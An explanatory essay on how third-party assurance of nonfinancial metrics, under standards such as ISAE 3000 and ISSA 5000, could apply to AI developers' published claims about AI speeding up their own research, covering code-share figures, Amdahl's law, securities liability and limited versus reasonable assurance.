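# Third-Party Assurance of Company-Reported Nonfinancial Metrics as a Precedent for Checking AI Research Speedup Claims

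## What an assurance engagement is

In an assurance engagement, an outside party checks a reported figure for people who had no part in producing it. A company publishes a number, such as its greenhouse gas emissions or its rate of workplace injuries. An outside firm gathers evidence on the number and issues a written conclusion, which investors, lenders, customers or regulators can read alongside the number. The most familiar form of assurance is the audit of a company's accounts. Audit is one branch of assurance, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international rules for both.

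Large companies now routinely have nonfinancial figures checked. A study by three accountancy bodies found that 98% of large companies worldwide reported some sustainability data in 2023, and about 73% obtained assurance on at least part of it, up from 51% in 2019 (FM magazine, *More companies seek assurance on sustainability reporting, study shows*). The part checked can be very small. In an earlier round of the same research, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2023) counted a company as having assurance if an outside firm had checked a single greenhouse gas number.

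### Why readers discount a company's own figure

A company that reports on itself chooses the measure, calculates it and decides whether to publish the result. It can make itself look better at each step without lying. Suppose a factory's electricity use rises by 5% in a year when its output rises by 10%. The owner can truthfully report either a 5% increase in electricity use or a fall of about 4.5% in electricity per tonne of product, and will probably feature the fall. The owner also makes smaller decisions in the calculation, such as whether to count the warehouse across the road or how to fill in a month when the meter failed. In a bad year the owner may not report at all, so the published figures come disproportionately from good years.

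A reader without access to a company's meters and ledgers cannot tell whether the company is careful, careless or dishonest, so the sensible response is to trust every company's figures less. This penalizes careful companies, so they have a reason to pay for an outside check even where no law requires one. The IAASB similarly says that many companies may need assurance to satisfy investors and lenders, whatever the regulator requires.

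Third-party assurance is best at catching errors in how a company calculated a figure. It is less effective at catching problems with the company's choice of metric, and it does almost nothing about companies that don't report a figure, because an assurance provider can only check a figure that exists.

### The five elements

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general international standard for this work. Under it, an assurance provider, which the standard calls a "practitioner", gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion that will raise other people's confidence in the reported information. The engagement requires a three-party relationship, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Work that lacks any one of these may still be useful, but it does not qualify as assurance.

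Imagine a tile factory whose owner reports that the site used 41,300 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2025.

The three parties are the owner, the assurance provider and the intended users, who will rely on the figure. Here the user might be a bank that has tied the interest rate on a loan to the factory's energy use. The owner may be one of the users but cannot be the only one, and the provider cannot be the owner or a user. The owner usually hires and pays the provider, which creates an obvious conflict of interest, but ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, points out that users can also do the hiring. ICAEW also advises providers to turn down work if they cannot identify a typical user, because they could not judge whether the criteria suit that user's purpose.

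The subject matter is the electricity that flowed into the factory's kilns and lights during 2025, and the 41,300 is information about that flow. The assurance practitioner's job is to check whether the information properly represents the subject matter. The IAASB defines a misstatement as any difference between the reported information and what a proper measurement under the criteria would have given. Misstatements can be deliberate or accidental, and they include omissions.

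Criteria are the written rules for working out the figure. Suppose the factory bought 38,000 megawatt-hours from the grid and generated another 3,300 from panels on its roof. The right answer is 41,300 if the rule is "all electricity consumed on site", but if the rule is "all electricity purchased", it is 38,000, and an owner who reported 41,300 has overstated it by nearly 9%. Readers therefore need to see the rule as well as the number. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Before accepting the work, the provider has to test whether the rules are too vague or too slanted to use.

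The provider then gathers evidence. It can read the electricity bills, ask the utility to confirm the monthly totals directly, add them up again, test the calibration of the meter on the roof, compare electricity use with the number of tiles the factory fired, and ask the site manager about any month that looks odd. The IAASB ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside it, direct observation above secondhand accounts, and documents above recollections, with exceptions for outside sources who are ill-informed or biased. By that ranking, the 38,000 is better supported than the 3,300, because a separate company metered and billed the grid electricity, while the only record of the solar electricity comes from the owner's equipment.

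Finally, the provider writes a conclusion, and its wording depends on how much work the owner paid for. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the provider gives a positive opinion that the figure is properly stated. For limited assurance, the lower level, the provider reports only that it found nothing to suggest a material error, meaning one that could change a reader's decision.

With either wording, the conclusion covers only the reported total for 2025. The provider does not judge whether 41,300 megawatt-hours is a lot for a tile factory, predict use in 2026, or explain the figure. If electricity use fell in 2025, the cause might have been a better kiln or a six-week strike, and the provider could confirm the total without knowing which.

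### What assurance is not

Certifiers and rating agencies also evaluate companies from the outside, but they don't necessarily verify the figures a company publishes. A certifier decides whether a product or system meets a standard. The tile factory could be certified under ISO 50001, the international standard for energy management systems, and still publish the wrong total, because the certifier looked at how the factory manages its energy and had no need to verify the 41,300. Certification and assurance can overlap, since assurance providers can report on systems and legal compliance as well as on figures. A rating agency forms its own opinion of how well a company performs, often by applying its own scoring method to the company's published numbers, so if the 41,300 is wrong, the rating may well be wrong too.

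Consultants work for the client. They might help the owner choose meters or design a spreadsheet, and normally only the owner reads what they write, so the third party is missing. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) also classes readiness assessments, a kind of practice run for assurance, as consulting. In ICAEW's view, a firm that does a readiness assessment and then the assurance engagement has to be careful not to start preparing the figure it will later check.

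In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the outside firm settle on a list of steps, and the firm carries them out and reports what it found. It might report that it compared twelve electricity bills with the ledger and found that all of them matched. The firm offers no conclusion about the yearly total, so readers have to judge for themselves how well the matching bills support it.

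Agreed-upon procedures can be the most a company can get if it lacks a reasonable basis for its own claim. The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) describes an invented day care centre that advertises stricter policies than the law requires, including three carers for every eight small children where the regulations ask for two for every ten. Parents and regulators ask for a report on whether the advertising is accurate. The owner would like an accountant's opinion, but the American rules for that kind of work require the centre to make the claim formally first and have a reasonable basis for it. The centre has no such basis, so it settles for agreed-upon procedures instead and plans to improve its own processes before asking for an opinion again.

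The last distinction, and the most important for what follows, is who produces the figure. In the engagements described so far, the company produces it and the provider checks it, which the IAASB calls an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the provider does the measuring. It reads the factory's meters, applies the rule and calculates its own total. The IAASB also counts this as assurance, provided that the provider gathers evidence as thoroughly as it would when checking someone else's figure. For instance, a firm doing a direct engagement would test the calibration of the monitoring devices where relevant, while a firm that merely compiled the owner's emissions data would not.

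The drawback of a direct evaluation is that the outside party, though independent of the company, is not independent of the figure, because it calculated the figure itself and nobody else has checked it. The company cannot fix this by signing a statement that adopts the figure as its own, because the engagement is still a direct one under the IAASB's rules.

On the other hand, direct work suits subjects that companies do not yet know how to measure. American standard-setters created a "direct examination" in 2020 and, as CPA Practice Advisor (2020) explained at the time, the service should help with new nonfinancial subjects for which companies lack the expertise in-house. The company need not measure anything or make a formal claim, though it must still accept responsibility for the underlying subject matter. (American accountants use "attestation" for the whole family of services, including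 direct examinations and agreed-upon procedures, which is a reliable source of confusion.)

### The standards and who may use them

ISAE 3000 is the general-purpose standard for assurance on almost anything except historical financial information, which has its own rules. The IAASB wrote it with accountants in mind, but other competent providers may use it if they follow ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants. IFAC found that 95% of audit firms applied ISAE 3000 in 2021, compared with 38% of other providers.

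ISAE 3410 adds requirements for greenhouse gas statements. Providers apply it in addition to ISAE 3000, so the same providers may use both. The IAASB will withdraw ISAE 3410 when its replacement takes effect (IAASB, 2025).

That replacement is ISSA 5000, which the IAASB issued in November 2024 for all sustainability information, including emissions. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so 2027 is the first mandatory year for companies that report by calendar year, though providers may adopt it earlier. Providers from any profession may use it if they meet similar conditions on ethics and quality management. It covers only attestation engagements, not direct evaluations. According to the August edition of the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), providers in a country that has not yet adopted ISSA 5000 may keep using ISAE 3000, as long as they do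 not claim to comply with the international standards.

The United States has its own standards, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A provider uses AT-C 105, which contains the concepts common to all attestation work, together with either AT-C 205 for examinations, which give reasonable assurance, or AT-C 210 for reviews, which give limited assurance. These standards are for certified public accountants and, according to the AICPA (2026), apply to reports on entities outside the regime that governs auditors of listed companies. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes a February 2026 draft that would rework all three sections and add new ones for sustainability information. If the AICPA's board adopts the draft, the changes would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

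Two more standards come from outside the accountancy profession. AccountAbility, a consulting and standards firm, owns AA1000AS and requires assurance providers to hold a licence to use it. These providers assess how a company identifies and responds to the concerns of the people it affects, and can also test particular figures. ISO 14064-3, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the verification of greenhouse gas statements. Any competent verifier may use it, though many emissions schemes accept only accredited verifiers.

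These non-accountants are a large part of the market. The Trusted Professional's *CAQ Analysis* found that only 21% of the S&P 500 companies that obtained assurance on their 2022 environmental and social data used a public company auditor. Readers therefore learn little from the word "assurance" in an annual report unless they know who did the work and under which standard.

None of these standards mentions the speed of research, but ISAE 3000 is broad enough to cover it, and the IAASB points to that standard for company-reported matters unrelated to sustainability. AI developers have begun to publish figures on how far AI accelerates their own research and development. Like the factory owner, they choose the measure, calculate the figure and decide what to release. But the factory has a meter, and nobody has one for the research a laboratory would have done without AI. Can assurance check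 an AI developer's claim that AI has sped up its research?

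## What AI developers claim about their research speed

Developers base their acceleration claims on very different measurements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for how much code its engineers produce, how much faster its researchers think they work, how well Claude does on set tasks, how much of the research Claude leads, and how quickly AI models improve. The figures range from 26% to 52-fold, but they don't contradict one another, because each measures something different.

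### Code and other activity

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (To merge code is to add it to the company's shared codebase.) Daily output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026.

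Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic regards the 80% figure as conservative because its software for attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and some of the remaining code was generated by other programs rather than written by people.

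Both figures had risen by October 2026, when Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) used the code share as its headline. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September, and engineers in the third quarter each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

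Anthropic warned in June that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. The warning applies even more strongly to the 45-fold figure. If the two figures count the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and it is hard to believe that Anthropic's research sped up nearly that much over the summer.

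Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do this work, but the company did not save four years, because it had never thought the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time.

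OpenAI has mostly published figures on activity. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, and OpenAI counted every eight hours of their combined running time as one workday. Before June, agent-workdays were fewer than human workdays. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025.

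OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew a lot over the period, which by itself would let people run more experiments, and that "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including some project managers. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures and gives no overall multiplier. A further problem with agent-workdays is that an agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing something.

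### Researchers' own estimates

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

In one way the poll is a better measure than lines of code, because it asked about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway and so should leave out the 800 fixes and similar extras. It also asked directly what would have happened without AI, but respondents had to imagine the answer. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than they reported, partly because many may not have thought hard about the question and partly because METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

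### Tests on set tasks

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

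This is the cleanest of these measurements, because the task and the scoring stay fixed from one model to the next. It is also the easiest to misread, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic tells readers not to treat it as a real-world training speedup. The test does support comparing models with each other, or a model with a person, on one narrow task.

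Other tests come closer to research itself. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

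Anthropic also tested judgment. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time, a result Anthropic reports in a footnote.

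OpenAI tracks how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, using an AI classifier to identify the successful attempts. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed a human to step in at least once.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how far AI has automated its research. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

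To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and had Claude rate its own contribution to each one on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, writes that outsiders would need a method shared by all developers, and a check on Claude's ratings by a third party or another company's model, to verify the result. Anthropic has promised part of the access such a check would require. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company to monitor this index, among other things.

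Anthropic published the index together with figures on how it oversees its agents and divides up its computing power. It describes computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That seems right, because computers record their usage automatically, whereas someone has to decide whether Claude "led" a task or merely helped with it.

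Even a perfectly rated index would not measure research speed. If a researcher handed a whole experiment to Claude and got the result no sooner than before, the index would still go up.

### The overall pace of progress

Most readers presumably want to know how much faster AI models are improving. Outsiders can partly measure this without the developers' help. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on that index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete, shows a similar but smaller acceleration. Anthropic cites a doubling time for task length of about four months, down from seven, a 75% increase in the rate of growth.

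None of this shows that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code in April 2024, so AI-written code probably did not cause the acceleration, at least at Anthropic.

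Claims about research speed also depend on the metric a company chooses. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a month after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a laboratory could make large advances in that stage without changing the loss.

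Claims about overall pace are much more modest than the figures for code. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to an estimate of roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

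### Amdahl's law

Engineers can produce 8 or 45 times as much code while research goes less than twice as fast, or about twice as fast, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, 80 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 10 and the other 20 stay the same. The project now takes 30 hours, an overall speedup of 3.3 times. If coding had taken only 50 of the 100 hours, the project would now take 56.25 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

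This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning in 1967 to argue that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits. In general form:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, s is the speedup of that part, and S is the overall speedup.

| Share of original time that AI speeds up (p) | Part is 8 times faster | Part is 45 times faster | Part takes no time at all |
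|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

When coding is half the work, raising the gain in coding speed from eightfold to 45-fold barely changes the overall speedup. The share p matters far more, and none of the published figures gives it. It is a share of the time the work took before AI arrived, whereas the 80% of code that Claude writes, the 26% of work that it leads and the 90% on which it collaborates are shares of what the company does now. Using 26% or 90% as p would give a meaningless limit on Anthropic's research speedup, of 1.35 times or 10 times respectively, however good Claude became.

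Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had sped up an important piece of the software that trains its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that piece must have accounted for about 5% of the training time. A company that published only the 23% figure would have been accurate but would have misled readers about the overall speedup.

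Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disagree about how much faster labour must become to double a whole laboratory's progress. Anthropic has estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times more than it does now before overall progress doubled. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood interprets this as a 40-fold speedup of labour and argues that about 5-fold would be enough. It also reads another group's forecasting model as requiring about 8-fold. Under Amdahl's law, a doubling at 5-fold implies that labour was the bottleneck for about 63% of the original time, while a doubling at 40-fold implies about 51%. The two sides may not be using this exact formula, but it shows that a modest disagreement about this share could explain the gap between their figures.

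Both companies describe the kind of bottleneck the law predicts. Anthropic says its engineers now produce code faster than humans can review it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It also expects computing power to become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

Amdahl's law is only a rough guide, because it assumes that people do the same work as before, one step after another, and AI changes which work gets done. A team might use its spare hours to try ideas it would once have skipped, one of which might turn out to be worth more than the original project, or it might use them to build tooling it didn't need. The law doesn't account for this difference, but it does show that an eightfold rise in code can't be read as an eightfold rise in research speed.

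### Who answers for a figure in a securities filing

Most of these numbers come from essays and blog posts, but Anthropic put the 45-fold and 90% figures in a registration statement, where US law treats errors much more severely. The ordinary registration process does not require an independent check of figures like these, though an investor might assume that someone independent has checked everything in the document.

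The auditor's opinion in a registration statement covers the company's financial statements and their notes, but not the description of the business or operating figures such as code per engineer. This difference showed in Anthropic's October filing, which had third-quarter code figures but no third-quarter accounts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it unrealistic to expect full statements of the required standard within 26 days.

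The banks that sell the shares, known as underwriters, usually also get a comfort letter from the auditor, which describes the checks the auditor has made on numbers elsewhere in the document. The letter is private to the underwriters, and investors can't rely on it. US auditing standards restrict it to information from accounting records, or from other records under the same internal controls. The standards bar auditors from commenting on something merely because they can count it, and give the floor area of a company's buildings as an example. Lines of code are counted from a software repository rather than accounting records, so a comfort letter would almost certainly leave them out.

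The SEC does not verify the figures either. Anthropic (2026) sent the SEC a confidential draft for review in June. In such reviews, SEC staff can ask a company to explain or define a number, but they do not audit it. Every prospectus must state that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

In January 2020, the SEC issued guidance on the performance metrics that companies discuss alongside their financial results. The SEC expects a company to define each metric and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it, and the effect on the results. The SEC's examples include the number of active users, staff turnover, and total energy consumed, so the tile factory's 41,300 megawatt-hours would qualify. Code per engineer is the same kind of metric.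 However, the guidance applies directly only to metrics in management's discussion of results, not to those elsewhere in the filing, and it does not require an outside check.

The company is therefore responsible for the figure. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material misstatement or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from misleading readers. The company is liable even if the error was honest. The auditor is liable only for the parts it certified. Directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing the statement. This liability gives underwriters a strong reason to ask Anthropic how it counts code, but they ask to protect themselves and do not publish a conclusion.

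Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, the core of Anthropic's business plan. An investor who accepts that plan has good reason to care how much of the work Claude already does, so even a technical measure like code output could be material, which in securities law means important to a reasonable investor. A company that reported a 45-fold rise in code without disclosing that this greatly overstates the gain in productivity could mislead investors and would run a legal risk, even if the count were accurate.

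The SEC has also brought several cases of its own over "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI does. One was against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human intervention, and that Presto had for a time failed to disclose that another company owned and ran the technology. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, citing among other things the company's poor finances.

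The false claim in that case was about whether a person had stepped in on individual orders at particular restaurants, which investigators could find out. They could check Anthropic's code count in much the same way, by going through the repository, but there is no record of the work that those 130 researchers would have done without Claude.

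## Limited and reasonable assurance

The standards offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the provider accepts. They don't set a number of hours. A provider could spend an afternoon or three months in Anthropic's code repository, and anyone relying on its report would want to know which.

### The risk of a wrong conclusion

The standards call this engagement risk. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), a national edition of ISSA 5000, defines it as the risk that the provider reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. The definition doesn't include the risk that a provider wrongly concludes that a correct figure is misstated.

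For reasonable assurance, the provider has to reduce engagement risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the risk can be higher than that but still has to be acceptable in the circumstances. ISAE 3000, which would cover an AI developer's figures, defines the two levels the same way, and neither standard gives the acceptable risk as a percentage.

Auditors often treat engagement risk as the chance that the figure was materially wrong to begin with, multiplied by the chance that the provider's work misses the error. In a hypothetical case where the first chance is 20% and the second is 25%, engagement risk is 5%. If the company's records are poor and the first chance is 50%, the provider has to do enough work to bring the second down to 10% to keep engagement risk at 5%. This is why engagements at both levels begin with an assessment of where errors are likely to be.

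Limited assurance needs a minimum level because its conclusion is easier to reach when the provider does less work. Even a provider that examined no records could truthfully report that it had found nothing wrong. ISSA 5000 therefore requires the provider to aim for a "meaningful" level of assurance, one likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

This is a low floor and a slightly odd one, since it refers to the confidence of readers and not to the chance of catching an error, and the provider decides for itself what counts as meaningful. According to the IAASB's implementation guide, limited assurance covers everything from just above that floor to just below reasonable assurance, with no minimum amount of testing. Two companies can both truthfully advertise limited assurance when one provider did several times as much work as the other. (The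 AI Assurance Levels, a scale proposed in January 2026 for audits of AI developers, have four steps instead of two.)

The company and the provider normally agree on the level of assurance in their contract, unless the law sets it. Under ISSA 5000, the provider may not agree to switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through the engagement without a reasonable justification. If it does switch, it may not ignore the evidence it has already gathered.

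### What the provider does at each level

Suppose the owner of the tile factory also runs 2,000 shops, and reports that the shops emitted 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 from gas heating and electricity. Each shop sends head office a yearly return with its meter readings. Head office converts the readings into tonnes and adds them up.

The provider first works out how the total could be wrong. In a limited engagement it does this for each disclosure, so it can assess how likely the 50,000 tonnes, as a single item, is to be materially wrong. In a reasonable engagement it has to assess each assertion in the figure separately. The IAASB lists the assertions in a typical emissions total. For the shops, they include that every shop is in the total (completeness), that the emissions are the company's own (responsibility), that head office used the right conversion factors (accuracy), that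 the shops burned the gas in 2025 (cutoff), and that the method matches last year's (consistency).

The finer breakdown matters because different errors need different tests. A provider that checks returns against gas bills will catch a mistyped meter reading but miss a shop that sent no return. To find that shop, it has to start from something like a list of leases and look for the matching returns. A provider doing limited assurance might think of this too, but only reasonable assurance requires it to consider completeness separately. ISAE 3000 is looser still at the limited level, where it requires the provider to identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise and concentrate its work there.

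The provider also considers the company's internal controls, the routines meant to keep errors out of the total. Suppose head office's software rejects any return that differs from last year's by more than 30%. For limited assurance, the provider can learn about the company's systems by asking people, and it need not examine individual controls like this one unless it plans to rely on them. For reasonable assurance, it has to identify the controls that matter, judge whether they would catch the errors it is worried about, and do more than ask to confirm that the company uses them, perhaps by following a rejected return through the system. It also has to treat the possibility of managers overriding the controls as a serious fraud risk, so it tests any adjustments head office made while compiling the total. For limited assurance, the provider need only ask about the material adjustments.

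The provider then gathers evidence on the figure itself. Limited assurance emphasizes asking questions and comparing numbers, and reasonable assurance emphasizes testing the records, but ISSA 5000 doesn't strictly divide the work this way. At both levels, the provider has to reconcile the reported total with the underlying records, and the standard doesn't specifically require it to check individual items against documents at either level. A provider doing reasonable assurance does have to test the figure directly wherever it judges the risk to be near the top of the scale. It also has to consider asking outsiders, such as the gas supplier, to confirm the amounts.

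Reasonable assurance requires more precise comparisons than limited assurance. If the shops' opening hours rose by 4%, a provider doing limited assurance might expect only that emissions rose too, while a provider doing reasonable assurance needs to estimate emissions precisely enough to reveal a material error.

The provider also has less freedom to accept an explanation in a reasonable engagement. The IAASB gives the example of a company whose water use falls sharply while its production stays constant. The managers say they fixed some leaks and installed low-flow fixtures. In a limited engagement, the provider considers this answer and decides whether to look further, and it may ask for the repair invoices. In a reasonable engagement, it must obtain evidence for the answer. It may also inspect the water bills, because a month of missing data would lower the reported water use too.

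The requirements for estimates differ in a similar way. Suppose landlords pay the heating bills for 300 of the shops, and the company estimates those shops' emissions from their floor area. For limited assurance, the provider evaluates whether the method is appropriate and whether the company applied it consistently. For reasonable assurance, the provider must also do at least one of three things: test the method, assumptions and data; make its own estimate for comparison; or use evidence from later events, such as a heating bill that a landlord provides in the spring. These rules are probably the most relevant to acceleration claims, because a claim about what researchers would have done without AI is entirely an estimate.

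The two levels are most alike once the provider suspects a material error. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the provider revises its risk assessment and gathers more evidence. In a limited assurance engagement, it must also do more work than it planned, which the IAASB calls a "deep dive", until it either concludes that the figure is unlikely to be materially wrong or establishes that it is. Limited assurance is therefore weakest at noticing problems.

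### The chance of noticing an error

Sampling shows how large this weakness can be. Suppose 5% of the shops' returns, or 100 out of 2,000, are wrong. The provider picks some returns at random and checks them against the gas and electricity bills. If a share e of the returns is wrong, the chance that a sample of n returns contains at least one wrong return is approximately:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With a sample of 10, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With a sample of 60, it is 95%.

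| Share of returns that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 10 finds one | Chance that a sample of 60 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% |

The sample sizes are illustrative, and the standards don't prescribe any. ISSA 5000 requires a provider that uses sampling to choose a sample large enough to keep the risk of a misleading sample at "an appropriately low level". A provider doing limited assurance might not sample at all.

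A clean result is also much weaker evidence when the sample is small. If all 10 returns are right, the provider can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of all returns are wrong. If all 60 are right, the limit falls to about 5%. Either provider could truthfully write that it had found no errors.

Wrong returns don't always make the total materially wrong. If the shops are all the same size and each wrong return is 10% too low, the errors reduce the total by only 0.5%, which few readers would care about. But if one enormous shop accounts for a fifth of the emissions, an error in its return alone could make the total materially wrong, and a random sample of 60 has only a 3% chance of including it. A sensible provider would therefore check that shop separately and sample the rest.

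The size of the population hardly matters. A sample of 60 would work about as well on the 15,000 or so tasks in Anthropic's automation index, where Claude rated its own contribution, as it does on 2,000 shops. But the provider would need a way to recognize a wrong rating, just as it can check a shop's figure against the gas bill.

### How the conclusions read

The limited wording below comes from the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), and the reasonable wording from its implementation guide.

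| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The key words | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" | "In the practitioner's opinion, the sustainability information is" |
| What follows them | that the report is not fairly presented, in all material respects | fairly presented, in all material respects |
| For the shops | We found nothing to make us think that the 50,000 tonnes is materially wrong | The 50,000 tonnes is right, give or take an immaterial error |

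The limited conclusion is a double negative, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the positive one. In the IAASB's model, the provider therefore warns readers that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. A limited report also normally summarizes the work done. This summary may be the most useful part of the report, because limited engagements vary so much and it can show whether the provider visited forty shops or telephoned two managers.

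Neither form of conclusion shows how many errors the provider found. At both levels, the provider has to tell managers about every error that isn't clearly trivial and ask them to correct it, so a clean conclusion may come after many corrections.

Some experimental evidence suggests that readers notice the difference between the levels. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, showed participants reports with different kinds of assurance statement. Participants found the environmental and social information more reliable when it was assured. They placed more confidence in a report when the assurance was at the reasonable level and came from a leading accountancy firm rather than a specialist consultant.

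This result is encouraging but inconclusive. People can trust one statement more than another without knowing how much more work went into it, and the provider's reputation seems to have mattered as well as the level of assurance. Participants in an experiment also read the statement because they are given it, whereas an investor may see only the words "externally assured" on the cover of an annual report, which are equally true at both levels.

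### What companies buy

Most companies that buy assurance buy limited assurance. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (IFAC, 2026) describes a study in which 75% of about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions obtained assurance on at least some of their sustainability information in 2024. *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026) reports that 83% of the engagements in the same study gave limited assurance. Among the hundred largest American companies, 88% obtained some assurance, and 99% of the assurance reports gave limited assurance.

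The worldwide share has barely changed. It was also 83% in 2019 and was 80% in 2021, according to earlier IFAC data. If companies treated limited assurance as a first step, reasonable assurance would probably have become more common by now. But some companies may have moved up to reasonable assurance while newcomers, which usually start with limited assurance, kept the overall share steady.

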